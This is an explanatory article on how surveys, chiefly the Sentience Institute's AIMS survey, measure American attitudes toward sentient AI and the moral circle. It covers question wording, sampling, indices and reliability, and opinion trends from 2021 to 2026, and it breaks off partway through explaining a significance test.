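# Public opinion on sentient AI and the moral circle: how surveys measure it and whether the findings replicate

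## What are surveys asking when they ask about sentient AI and the moral circle?

Since 2021, researchers have asked the public how people should treat an artificial intelligence that could feel, including whether it would deserve respect, whether it should have legal rights, and whether anyone should build it. Much of the evidence comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS), which the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit think tank, has run among US adults since that year. Respondents are usually judging an imagined being, with little to go on except the wording of the question. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reported that 17% of its main 2024 sample thought sentient AIs already existed, 45% thought they did not, and 38% were not sure.

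### The moral circle

The moral circle is the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter morally. The historian William Lecky introduced the idea in 1869, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularised it in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer described a history in which people first gave weight to the interests of their family and tribe, then their nation and race, and eventually, at least in principle, all humans. He thought the circle should also include most animals, because drawing the line at the human species seemed to him as arbitrary as drawing it at race. Scholars still disagree about whether the circle has grown in this way, partly because people's actions often differ from what they profess.

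Sentience Institute's *Our Perspective* describes the moral circle as a set of concentric rings. Beings at the centre get full consideration, people discount the interests of those further out, and beings outside the circle get no consideration. The rings simplify how people treat different beings. Americans, for example, treat the bald eagle, their national bird, far better than most other birds, which sit near the edge of the circle or beyond it. The institute also distinguishes the circle people say they endorse from the one their behaviour implies, and an individual's circle from the one a society's laws and norms express. Questionnaires record what individuals say, so drawing conclusions about laws and norms, the institute's main interest, requires further evidence.

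### Sentience, consciousness and subjective experience

A being is sentient if it can feel good or bad, for example by being happy or by suffering. Consciousness is the capacity to have experiences of any kind. A machine that experienced colours but never felt anything good or bad would be conscious but not sentient.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) used "subjective experience" as an umbrella term for both. The survey defined it for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view", with perceiving and feeling as examples. Someone could therefore agree that an AI has subjective experience because it perceives things, but not accept that it can suffer. A percentage for "subjective experience" may not measure the same belief as a percentage for "sentience". Psychologists also use a looser term, mind perception, for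 how far people attribute thinking, feeling and other mental capacities to something.

### Four opinions that polls tend to blur

The belief that an AI can feel is an opinion about a matter of fact. When Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 US adults in May 2024, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI systems already had subjective experience and a 60% chance that they would have it by 2100.

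Moral concern is how much a respondent says the treatment of a being matters for that being's own sake. People can also object to cruelty for other reasons. For example, someone with no moral concern for a robot dog may still dislike seeing a stranger kick it because it belongs to a neighbour, or because a person who kicks robots may go on to kick real dogs.

Supporting legal rights for sentient AI is a stronger commitment than expressing concern for it, and fewer people do so. In the 2023 AIMS data, 71% agreed that sentient AI deserves respectful treatment, while 38% supported legal rights for it. *Protecting sentient artificial intelligence* (Martínez and Winter, 2021) asked people to assume that sentient AI existed, then asked whether it should have personhood (legal recognition as a holder of rights) and standing (the ability to bring a case to court). About a third would grant these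 in at least some cases, the lowest share for any group the survey asked about. The researchers concluded that ordinary people do not base legal status on the capacity to feel pleasure and pain alone.

Surveys also measure support for policies, such as a ban on building sentient AI. In the main 2023 round of AIMS, 62% backed a ban, but this is not clear evidence of sympathy. One person may want a ban because the AI might suffer, and another because it might be dangerous. The second concern is common, with 59% of the public sample in Dreksler and colleagues agreeing that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than systems without it. Answers also depend on who would prevent the systems from being built. In the same survey, 41% agreed and 31% disagreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, while 31% agreed and 41% disagreed with an outright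 government ban.

### Who runs the surveys, and why

The Sentience Institute's launch announcement, *Introducing Sentience Institute* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), described the institute as a think tank "dedicated to the expansion of humanity's moral circle". The institute hopes for a society that gives full moral consideration to every sentient being, and it intends its research to help activists, donors and governments bring that about. Jacy Reese Anthis, who co-founded the institute and co-wrote the AIMS reports, has argued in an academic journal that expanding the circle should be a priority for protecting the beings of the far future (Anthis and Paez, *Moral circle expansion*). The institute also runs the Animals, Food, and Technology survey (AFT), which began in 2017 and covers attitudes to farming and meat (Pauketat, 2026, *2025 End of Year Summary*).

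That goal does not make the numbers wrong. The researchers preregister AIMS, meaning they publicly record their hypotheses and analysis plans before collecting the data, and they post the data for anyone to reanalyse. These practices help prevent them from picking out flattering results afterwards, but do much less to limit how they choose and word the questions. Those choices are probably where an organisation's outlook would most affect the results, because few people have settled views on this subject.

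Other teams have their own reasons for asking. Dreksler works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London, and her co-authors are mostly university academics. They say they worry that people may dismiss AI systems that do have experiences, or grow attached to systems that have none. One co-author, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, has written a book in favour of extending the moral circle beyond humans, so a separate team may still have a view on the question. Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises charities and funders, entered the field as a critic. Its *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* re-examined the AFT finding on slaughterhouse bans because animal advocates had begun citing that finding as a reason for bolder campaigns.

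### Samples and weighting

No survey reaches everybody, so it matters how researchers find respondents. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) distinguishes two methods. For a probability-based panel, the pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random from a list that covers most of the population, then invites people at those addresses or numbers to join. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement and usually for a small payment. Opt-in panels are cheap and fast. The companies that supply AIMS respondents, including Ipsos, Dynata and Disqo, recruit this way, as does Prolific, a platform popular with academics.

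Pew tested three probability-based panels and three opt-in samples on 28 subjects with good official figures, such as employment, smoking and voting. The panels' results differed from the official figures by 2.6 percentage points on average, and the opt-in samples' results by 5.8. All three opt-in samples came close on how people had voted in 2020, but on average they overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points. No official figure exists for how many Americans care about sentient AI, so nobody can run the same check on that question.

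Researchers usually correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches census figures. If women make up 60% of a sample but 50% of the population, each woman's answer counts a little less and each man's a little more. In 2024 the AIMS researchers weighted their main sample by age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured. If people who join survey panels are more curious about technology than others of the same age and income, the weighted sample will still overrepresent people who are curious about technology.

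Another, newer problem with opt-in panels is AI bots posing as respondents. In *Opt-in Online Research*, the pollster Langer (2026) cited work by Zhang and colleagues, who found signs of such bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases across most of the panels they checked, and in 41% at one.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will differ a little from the population by luck. The margin of error puts a size on that luck:

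**margin of error = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) ÷ n )**

Here *p* is the share of people giving an answer, written as a decimal, and *n* is the number of people in the sample. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, which means that about 95 in every 100 samples drawn the same way would give a result within this margin of the true figure. Pollsters normally set *p* at 0.5 because an even split produces the widest margin.

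For a result of 50% in a survey of 1,100 people, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,100), which is about 0.0296, or 3 percentage points. The result is consistent with anything from 47% to 53% in the whole population. Because the sample size is under the square root, halving the margin takes four times as many people.

The margin of error is larger for a comparison between polls than for a single figure. According to ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008), when opinion is evenly split, a change between two polls of 1,000 people each must reach 4.5 points to be statistically significant. Small groups within a sample also have wide margins, close to 7 points for 200 people. Weighting reduces precision too, because a sample in which some people count more than others behaves like a smaller one. The main AIMS sample of 2024 had 1,099 people but, after weighting, the precision of an unweighted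 sample of about 1,023, which raises the margin only from 3.0 to 3.1 points.

The formula for the margin of error assumes that every person had a known chance of selection, but most surveys on this subject use opt-in panels, where nobody knows that chance. *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), guidance from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, states that the margin does not apply to opt-in online surveys. Researchers commonly report one anyway. It is safest to treat it as a minimum. A change smaller than the margin could easily be luck, and a larger one might still come from who happened to join the panel.

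### Yes-saying and missing opinions

Many survey questions about sentient AI present a statement and ask whether the respondent agrees. This format encourages acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Hill and Roberts, in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, measured people's tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Across six surveys in the United States and China, with 53 questions in all, they randomly gave some respondents an original statement, such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump", and others its negation. If people answered only on content, the estimated share who believed in the endorsement would be the same with either wording. On most of the questions the estimates differed, and in some cases the original wording overstated belief by 40 or 50 percentage points.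 One explanation is that people fall back on agreeing when they do not know how to respond. Many people presumably do not know how to respond to questions about the moral standing of a machine that may not exist.

Yes-saying would inflate both agreement that sentient AI deserves respect and agreement that nobody should build it. High figures for both might reflect a considered view (that people should not create such a being but should treat it well if it comes to exist), or partly a habit of ticking "agree". Researchers can tell these explanations apart by reversing the statement for half the sample. They can also offer a choice between two opposing statements, which Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* recommends over the agree-disagree format.

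The percentage who agree also depends on whether people who choose "no opinion" are included in the total. For example, if 440 of 1,000 people agree that sentient AI should have legal rights, 360 disagree and 200 choose "no opinion", then 44% of everyone asked agrees. If the 200 are left out, agreement rises to 55% of the remaining 800, which is a majority.

Researchers can include or exclude "no opinion" answers when they calculate percentages, as long as readers know which they did. Pauketat and colleagues exclude them when calculating agreement in AIMS, so their percentages describe only people who expressed a view. In the 2017 AFT survey, excluding these answers raised support for banning slaughterhouses from 43% to 47%.

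### Repeating a result, and reading it correctly

A direct replication repeats a study with the same procedure and new respondents. It helps show whether a surprising result was a fluke, but it is much less useful for detecting a question that people misunderstand. Misunderstanding is a problem of construct validity, which is whether a question measures what researchers say it measures. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different procedure, for instance by rewording the question or by looking at what people do.

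A survey result can replicate and still be misinterpreted, which Rethink Priorities illustrates with vegetarians. Suppose pollsters ask "Are you a vegetarian?" and many of the people who say yes eat some meat, either because they use the word loosely or because the answer sounds virtuous. The pollsters ask a fresh sample the next year and get the same percentage. The result has replicated, but it would still be wrong to read that percentage as the share of people who eat no meat. To find the mistake, pollsters have to ask a different question, such as whether people eat any chicken or beef, or have people record their meals.

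The same reasoning applies to a statement such as "sentient AI deserves respect". If 70% of respondents agree one year and 70% agree the next, researchers have learned that people in that kind of sample reliably respond that way. They still don't know whether those who agreed would give anything up for the AI's sake, or even whether they were picturing a being that can suffer. A different research team that reuses the wording is doing a direct replication, but any misunderstanding the wording causes will also affect its results.

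## How do questionnaires turn moral concern for AI into a number?

How people interpret "sentient AI" depends first on the definitions researchers give them. AIMS defines "robots/AIs" as intelligent entities that humans have built, with or without a body, including robots, virtual copies of human brains and computer programs that solve problems. It describes sentient ones as able to feel happiness and suffering. These definitions cover both a copy of a person's mind and a chess program with those feelings.

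### From 86 questions to a handful of scores

*Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022) sets out the questionnaire for the first wave, and later waves have kept almost all of it. The main survey has 86 questions in six sections. The sections on moral consideration and AI's place in society come first, in random order, followed by forecasts about the future, attitudes to animals and the environment, psychological tendencies, and demographics. Most sections also randomise the order of their questions, so that one question does not always influence the answers to another. The researchers include an attention check, a question that anyone reading properly will get right, to find people who are clicking through for the payment.

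For most questions about how people should treat sentient AI, respondents read a statement and choose one of six answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". There is no neutral answer in the middle, but a separate "no opinion" option is available. The items on the moral circle and on legal rights read, in full:

- "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be included in the moral circle."
- "I support granting legal rights to sentient robots/AIs."

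The researchers did not define "moral circle" or "welfare" for respondents because they wanted to keep the survey short and avoid imposing their own concepts. They acknowledge that some respondents may have misunderstood the terms. "Legal rights" is just as open to interpretation. One respondent may think of a law against torturing machines, while another may think of a machine's right to own a house.

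In 2021, an average of 17% of respondents chose "no opinion" on items about the treatment of sentient AI, compared with 4% on items about animals and 5% on items about the environment. Respondents rate animals and the environment on the same moral circle statement, so an unfamiliar phrase can't be the main reason more of them had no opinion about AI. They seem to have found the subject itself harder to judge.

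Pauketat and colleagues exclude "no opinion" from the percentage who agree but include it in the averages, where they score it 4 and the other six answers 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. They argue that dropping these people from the averages would reduce statistical power and could bias the results if people without opinions differ from everyone else.

That is a reasonable choice, but it means the percentage and the average can change differently. Suppose that 50 of 100 people agree (scored 6), 30 disagree (scored 2) and 20 have no opinion (scored 4). Leaving out those with no opinion, agreement is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. The average score, which includes them, is (50 × 6 + 30 × 2 + 20 × 4) ÷ 100 = 4.4. If 25 agree, 15 disagree and 60 have no opinion in the next wave, the average falls to 4.2, but agreement is still 62.5%, so the percentage alone would not show that opinion had changed.

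Even the four raters who forecast the results before the first wave interpreted "agreement" differently. When predicting the share of people who would agree with each statement, two counted "somewhat agree" as agreement and two did not.

Respondents use a slider from 1 to 5 to show how much moral concern they think they should have for each of eleven kinds of AI, including companion robots, factory robots, video game characters, personal assistants, "complex language algorithms" and exact digital copies of human brains. The word "sentient" does not appear in these questions, so a low score for a factory robot may only mean that the respondent thinks it feels nothing. For mind perception, respondents use sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how far today's AIs can experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational.

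Respondents also type in how many years they think it will take for AI to become sentient. The researchers report the median, leaving out everyone who answered "never", so the figure describes only people who think sentient AI will arrive. In 2021, respondents entered 0 for "never" and −1 for "already". Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, swapped the two codes, the only wording change between those waves. The change was minor, but a respondent who carelessly typed 0 would have been excluded from the median in 2021 and would have lowered it in 2023.

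### What goes into each index

The researchers then average related items into indices. The table lists six of these indices, with their unweighted averages in Pauketat and colleagues' main 2024 sample.

| Index | Items in the average | Range | 2024 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Concern | 11 sliders, one for each kind of AI | 1 to 5 | 2.94 |
| Treatment | 6 statements, on respect, the moral circle, physical damage, reprogramming, torture, and AI welfare as a leading social issue | 1 to 7 | 3.98 |
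| Activism | 9 statements, on legal rights, welfare standards, research safeguards, campaigns, protests and bans on harmful uses | 1 to 7 | 3.81 |
| Caution | 3 statements, each supporting a global ban | 1 to 7 | 4.82 |
| Perceived Threat | 3 statements, on harm to oneself, to people in the USA and to future generations | 1 to 7 | 4.72 |
| Mind Perception | 4 sliders about current AI | 0 to 100 | 45.61 |

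Averaging several items reduces the effect of any one item's quirks, but it can also hide what people think. In 2021, about three quarters of those with an opinion agreed that sentient AI deserves respect, but only about a quarter agreed that AI welfare is one of the world's most important social issues. A Treatment score of 3.98, near the scale's midpoint of 4, can look like indifference even when most people agree with some items and disagree with others.

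The Caution index also measures more than its name suggests. One of its three items supports a ban on developing sentience in AI. The other two support bans on AI-enhanced humans and on robot-human hybrids, so a person who dislikes brain implants and has never thought about machine feelings can score high. The same Mind Perception score can reflect different views. A respondent who gives current AI 100 for thinking analytically, 100 for being rational and 0 for both emotions and feelings scores 50. Someone who puts all four sliders in the middle also scores 50, but only this second person thinks today's machines may feel something. In a separate 2023 questionnaire, the Sentience Institute built a mind perception index for language models from these four qualities and ten more, including self-control and friendliness, so its scores are not comparable with those in the table.

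In all the statement-based indices, including Treatment, agreeing with a statement always raises the score, so a habit of agreeing could inflate it. Pauketat and colleagues raise this possibility, but they take some reassurance from the fact that many respondents also called AI threatening and said it should be subservient to humans, which hardly looks like an effort to please. But respondents expressed those views by agreeing with statements too, so a habit of agreeing would have produced the same pattern.

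The correlations are better evidence against yes-saying. If yes-saying dominated the answers, people who scored high on Caution would tend to score high on the other indices too. In 2021, however, Caution was uncorrelated with moral consideration of sentient AI. Yes-saying may still inflate the percentages, but it can't be the main thing these indices measure.

### Placing beings in circles

AIMS respondents mostly judge AI by itself. An older instrument, the Moral Expansiveness Scale, covers the whole moral circle. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, had respondents place thirty entities in one of four zones:

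- **Inner circle (3 points):** the highest level of concern, with a personal sense of responsibility for how others treat the entity.
- **Outer circle (2 points):** moderate concern and a much weaker sense of obligation.
- **Fringes (1 point):** minimal concern and no obligation.
- **Outside (0 points):** no concern at all.

The thirty entities come from ten categories, three from each. The categories range from family and friends through outsiders, villains and animals to plants and the environment. Adding up the points gives a score between 0 and 90.

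The total combines how many beings a person cares about with how much they care. Someone who places all thirty entities on the fringes scores 30, and so does someone who places ten in the inner circle and shuts out the other twenty. A researcher has to look at the individual placements to tell these people apart.

None of the original thirty entities is a machine. In *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, Pauketat and Anthis (2022) therefore used a shorter list of twelve that included "robot" and "AI" alongside entries such as a refugee, a murderer, a chicken and an apple tree. The 283 Americans they recruited through Prolific scored an average of 17.3 out of 36.

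Scores on this adapted scale correlated only weakly with the same people's other answers about AI. Ignoring their sign, the correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. By comparison, willingness to campaign for AI rights and support for pro-AI policies correlated at 0.77. Only two of the scale's twelve entries are machines, and they supply at most 6 of the 36 points, so the total mostly reflects attitudes to people, animals and plants. The weak correlations therefore don't show that having a wide moral circle is irrelevant to concern for AI.

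### When concern has to be divided

On every scale described so far, respondents can give everyone the top score. In *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019) instead asked American respondents to divide 100 "moral units" among sixteen categories. These ranged from immediate family through friends, compatriots, all of humanity, mammals and other animals to plants, rocks and "all things in existence". Each unit could go to only one category, so giving more to mammals left fewer for the rest. The categories did not overlap, so units given to extended family did not also count for immediate family.

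When people divide a fixed budget of units among categories, someone who cares a lot about a category can still give it a low number. Someone who cares equally about all sixteen categories has to give each 6.25 units, while someone who cares about family, dislikes most strangers and feels a little for mammals might also give mammals 6. The task measures how much a being gets relative to the others, while a rating scale measures how much a person says the being matters at all. A government with one budget for several causes faces something like the allocation task. A law against cruelty to animals is closer to the rating scale, because it takes nothing away from a person's family.

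The fixed budget could have driven these results, so the researchers ran another study in which respondents could hand out as many units as they liked. In both versions, more liberal respondents gave a larger share of their units to nonhumans than more conservative respondents did.

A separate question in the same research produced the heat map, which is much better known than the allocation task. Respondents saw the sixteen categories drawn as numbered rings and clicked on the one that marked the extent of their moral circle. They were told that each number included all the lower ones, so a click on "all mammals" also included all humans. The researchers coloured the rings by where the clicks fell, with one map for liberals and another for conservatives, and the liberals' clicks were concentrated much further out.

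The map shows where people draw the outer boundary of their moral concern, not how strongly they feel about anyone inside it. The centre of the liberals' map is cold because few liberals clicked there to say that their concern stopped at family. Those who clicked on an outer ring were including their families and everything in between. Many people online have misread the colours as amounts of love, which would mean that liberals care intensely about trees and rocks and hardly at all about their own families. The allocation task, unlike the map, is relevant to whether liberals put less priority on humans than conservatives do.

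Both tasks measure moral concern for AI poorly because none of the sixteen categories is for machines. An AI fits only in the last category, beyond all plants and rocks, so respondents who want to include a sentient computer must also include all plants and rocks.

### Choosing which AI it would be worse to harm

In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) measured concern with a conjoint experiment instead of a rating scale. Market researchers use this method to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Each of 1,163 Americans recruited through Prolific read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose the one it would be more morally wrong to harm. Each person did this thirteen times, which gave the researchers 30,238 descriptions to analyse.

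The descriptions drew on eleven features, such as intelligence, language and type of body. To make comparison easier, each respondent saw only seven, which were chosen at random and stayed the same throughout. For most features, a computer randomly assigned each being one of three levels: "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent". One being might express emotions to a great extent but not cooperate with humans at all, while the other had a human-like body and expressed no emotions.

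Randomness is what lets the researchers separate the features. In any single choice up to seven things differ, and nobody can tell which of them decided it. Over thousands of choices, the beings that express emotions and the beings that don't are alike on average in everything else, so a difference in how often people choose them must come from emotion expression. In simplified form:

**effect of a feature = share chosen among beings with the feature − share chosen among beings without it**

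If respondents chose 61% of the beings that express emotions to a great extent and 39% of those that express none, the effect would be 22 percentage points. Ladak and colleagues used a regression to estimate all the effects together, and widened the margins of error because one person's thirteen choices tend to resemble each other.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
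| Moral judgment | to a great extent, against not at all | 23.7 |
| Emotion expression | to a great extent, against not at all | 22.1 |
| Emotion recognition | to a great extent, against not at all | 18.4 |
| Cooperation with humans | to a great extent, against not at all | 17.6 |
| Body | human-like, against none | 15.9 |
| Avoiding damage | to a great extent, against not at all | 12.2 |
| Human language | to a great extent, against not at all | 11.3 |
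| Autonomy | to a great extent, against not at all | 10.6 |
| Purpose | companionship, against three other purposes | 8.2 to 11.5 |
| Complexity | to a great extent, against not at all | 9.1 |
| Intelligence | to a great extent, against somewhat | 8.4 |

Acting on moral judgments and expressing emotions had the largest effects, and the difference between them is small enough that it could be due to chance. The paper's abstract lists human-like bodies first among the largest effects, but they ranked fifth, in a second group with emotion recognition and cooperation. Intelligence is hard to rank because its effect covers a smaller range than the others. Its lowest level was "somewhat", since a being with no intelligence could hardly have most of the other features.

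The experiment can't show that people care more about whether an AI is good than about whether it can suffer, because the researchers didn't describe any being in it as able to suffer. They deliberately described only behaviour, writing that a being "expresses emotions" without saying whether it feels them, since some people think machines never could.

The researchers explain the ranking by suggesting that people see AI as a threat and extend concern to it only when it shows good intentions. That may be right, but the data also fit the simpler explanation that respondents picked whichever being seemed more like a person. When the researchers asked twenty new participants to explain their choices, almost half said they had chosen AIs with features that made them seem more human. These answers lend some support to the simpler explanation, but twenty people are too few to settle the matter.

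Respondents also had to choose one of the two beings every time. A person who thinks harming a machine is never wrong still had to pick one, and might reasonably have picked the more human-like one. The effects therefore show which AIs people put ahead of others, but not how many people think harming any AI is wrong. It is also not very surprising that all eleven features had an effect, because seven were already popular in earlier research and the researchers added the other four because people in a pretest had rated them as especially important.

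### Three dimensions, or six

Researchers measure concern for AI in many ways, but some of these may measure the same thing. To check, they use factor analysis to look for sets of questions where people who score high on one usually score high on the others. A single underlying attitude, or factor, may explain the answers to all the questions in such a set.

Pauketat and Anthis applied this method to 38 questions from their survey. They covered the minds of current and future AIs, the worth of AIs' feelings compared with humans' feelings, the adapted Moral Expansiveness Scale, fairness, activism and policy. The researchers reported three dimensions:

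- **Mind perception:** how far people think AIs can think and feel.
- **Psychological expansion:** how widely people draw their moral circle.
- **Practical consideration:** whether people support fair treatment, rights and protective policies for AIs.

Pauketat and Anthis arrived at these three by grouping six statistical factors according to their meaning. They had tried every number of factors from one to six, and six fitted the data best. On one common measure of error, where many researchers look for 0.08 or less, the six-factor version scored 0.069 and the three-factor version 0.111. Mind perception combines three of the six factors, which cover current AIs' emotions, future AIs' emotions, and thinking ability at either time. Psychological expansion combines two, one mostly for people and familiar animals and the other for robots, AIs and apple trees.

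The grouping is sensible, and it is useful to know that believing in AI minds and supporting AI rights are partly separate attitudes. But the grouping is the researchers' interpretation, and part of the pattern may come from the question format. People tend to give similar answers to a block of similar questions on identical sliders, whatever the subject.

The finer division matters for AIMS because its Mind Perception index averages thinking and feeling, which came out as separate factors. Respondents also rated the thinking of current and future AIs as similar but their emotions as different. On average, they gave current AIs 36 out of 100 for mental capacities and future AIs 55. A question about "AI" that doesn't specify current or future systems could therefore get either rating, depending on which the respondent imagines.

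The researchers also sorted the respondents into groups. One statistical criterion suggested two groups and another suggested eight. The researchers chose three, with 63 people high on moral consideration, 110 low and 110 in between, and described these as a gradient rather than distinct types.

### One respondent, several scores

Ruth is an imaginary survey respondent. She thinks it would be wrong to make a machine suffer if it really could, but she puts people first and animals well ahead of machines. She doesn't think machines should have legal rights, and she has never heard of the moral circle.

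On the AIMS Treatment items, Ruth agrees that sentient AI deserves respect (6) and has no opinion about the moral circle (4). She somewhat agrees that damaging a sentient AI is wrong (5) and somewhat disagrees that reprogramming one is wrong (3). She strongly agrees that torturing one is wrong (7) and disagrees that AI welfare is a leading social issue (2). Her score is the average of these answers, 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5, a little above the middle of the scale. She would count as a supporter in a headline about respect, an opponent in one about legal rights, and neither in one about the moral circle.

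Next she takes the twelve-item version of the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Two of the items are "robot" and "AI", with no mention of sentience, and she places both on the fringes of moral concern, for 1 point each out of 3. Her other ten placements add up to 19, so her total is 21. That is above the average of 17.3 and suggests a wide moral circle, but she would still be above average if she had given "robot" and "AI" 0 points.

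The respondent then divides 100 moral units. She gives 91 to the nine human categories, 8 to animals and plants, and 1 to "all things in existence", the only category that could include a machine. By this measure she barely cares about AI. But when she has to click on the extent of her moral circle, she chooses the sixteenth ring because she wants to include a machine that can suffer. On the heat map, her moral circle is among the widest in the country.

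Ruth's answers are compatible, and she has not changed her mind. She has said that torturing a sentient machine is wrong, that machines in general belong on the fringes of her moral circle, that people get most of her concern when she has a limited amount to give, and that her circle has no outer limit. If one survey finds that most people care about sentient AI and another finds that hardly anyone does, the first thing to check is whether respondents had to trade concern for one group against concern for another.

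### How reliable are the scores?

A scale can be reliable in two ways. The items in it can agree with one another, and the same people can give similar answers when they take it again. For the first, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 in ordinary cases. Values above about 0.7 generally pass as acceptable. In its standardised form, with *k* items and an average correlation of *r* between them:

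**alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)**

Alpha goes up when the items are more closely related, but also when there are more of them. Three items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.75, while twelve items with an average correlation of 0.25 give 0.80.

Pauketat and Anthis's Moral Expansiveness Scale is close to the second case. They found an alpha of 0.80 for its twelve items, which suggests that the items are only loosely related, as one would expect of a list that includes both a neighbour and an apple tree. Their other measures of moral consideration also had high alphas: 0.82 for mind perception of current AIs, 0.86 for mind perception of future ones, 0.89 for support for pro-AI policies, and 0.91 for the fairness items. Alpha was only 0.50 for identity threat, the feeling that AI undermines what is special about humans, even after they removed its worst item.

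The activism scale has the highest figure, 0.93, which deserves some suspicion. The scale originally had six items. Three were about acting for AI, such as joining an online campaign against discrimination, and three were about acting against it, such as signing a petition to protect people from harmful AI. The researchers expected people who supported one kind of action to reject the other, but those who agreed with the first kind tended to agree with the second too. The researchers therefore dropped the three items about acting against AI, as their preregistered rules allowed.

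They suggest that respondents found those items confusing. Some people may also like activism in general, or sincerely want to protect both humans and machines. Yes-saying would produce the same result. Removing the items raised alpha but also removed the scale's best check on yes-saying. The three remaining items have an average correlation of roughly 0.8, so they are close to being one question asked three times.

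The 2021 report gives no alphas for the AIMS indices, but the data are public and anyone can calculate them. Alpha would probably be respectable for an eleven-slider index such as Moral Concern, partly because it tends to rise with the number of items. It would not show whether respondents understood the questions.

The six studies in *Moral expansiveness* supported the reliability and validity of the original thirty-item scale, but there is less evidence that scores are stable over time. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) tested a shorter version and found that people's scores stayed moderately stable when they took it again. This is encouraging for attitudes to relatives, refugees and chimpanzees, which most people have had years to form, but it is weak evidence about attitudes to sentient machines, which neither scale includes.

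The AIMS reports compare the averages of separate samples, so they can't show whether individuals stick to their answers. If half the sample would answer differently a month later, with as many moving up as down, the average would stay the same and opinion would look settled when it was close to random. Ladak and colleagues' experiment can't show this either. Some researchers repeat an early choice near the end of a conjoint survey to see how many people switch, but Ladak and colleagues drew a new random pair for each of the thirteen choices.

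The meaning of the items may also have changed since 2021. A respondent who rated "complex language algorithms" that year was probably guessing at what the phrase meant, while one who rated them in 2024 may have used ChatGPT, so the two may have been judging different things. Researchers can test for this by checking whether the items in an index relate to one another in the same way in each wave, but the AIMS reports include no such test.

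The shortage of retests matters most for the two statements quoted earlier, on the moral circle and on legal rights. News stories and advocates usually cite single items like these, not the indices. Alpha needs at least two items, so researchers can't calculate it for either statement alone. They would have to ask the same people again to find out how much of the 38% support for legal rights is firm opinion and how much is guessing.

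## How have Americans' answers changed since 2021?

Between 2021 and 2026, Americans became less likely to say that a sentient AI would deserve good treatment and more likely to see AI as a danger. These findings come from the five main waves of the AIMS survey, each of which surveyed a new sample of US adults.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | November to December | 1,232 |
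| 2023 | April to June | 1,169 |
| 2024 | November to December | 1,099 |
| 2025 | November | 1,151 |
| 2026 | November | 1,344 |

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the first two waves. The Sentience Institute also ran two supplementary surveys, one in 2023 on AI safety and one in 2025 on how people react to AI's mental faculties. These had their own questionnaires, so their figures don't belong in the same series as the main waves.

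### What fell and what rose

The 2026 figures below come from Sentience Institute's announcement of the results, *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026), and from Gault's news story, *Americans Don’t Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It* (2026). The announcement gives the 2025 results only in charts, so the table leaves that year out. The percentages exclude people with no opinion, except in the row on whether current AI is sentient, where everyone could answer "not sure".

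| Item | 2021 | In between | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient AI deserves respect | 75% | 71% in 2023 | 64% |
| Sentient AI belongs in the moral circle | 48% | lower in 2023, not significantly | 37% |
| Supports welfare standards for sentient AI | 59% | lower in 2023, not significantly | 51% |
| Supports legal rights for sentient AI | 37% | 38% in 2023 | 31% |
| Some current AI is sentient | 18% | 17% in 2024 | 17% |
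| AI may harm future generations | 69% | threat index significantly higher in 2023 | 82% |
| Supports a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 58% | 62% in 2023, 66% in 2024 | 69% |

Gault reports 63% for respect in 2026 and the institute reports 64%, probably because of rounding. Gault also describes the 82% as people who believe sentient machines will harm humans. But the 2021 figure in the same story, 69%, matches the AIMS item on whether AI "may be harmful to future generations of people", which is a weaker claim and doesn't mention sentience.

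Americans' beliefs about whether AI is or could be sentient have changed much less since 2021 than their views on whether a sentient AI would have a moral claim on anyone. The share who think some AI is already sentient stayed at about one in six. In 2021, 35% thought sentient AI could ever be possible, 24% thought it could not, and 42% were unsure. In the main 2024 sample, Pauketat and colleagues found 35%, 25% and 40%. Americans have apparently not concluded that AI can't be sentient.

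### Could the fall in respect be luck?

The fall from 75% to 64% is large enough to test by hand. The standard test for two percentages divides the difference between them by the amount that luck alone would typically produce:

**z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √( p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two shares, *n₁* and *n₂* are the sample sizes, and *p* is the share in both samples combined. If opinion had not changed, *z* would fall between −1.96 and 1.96 in about 95 of 100 such comparisons.

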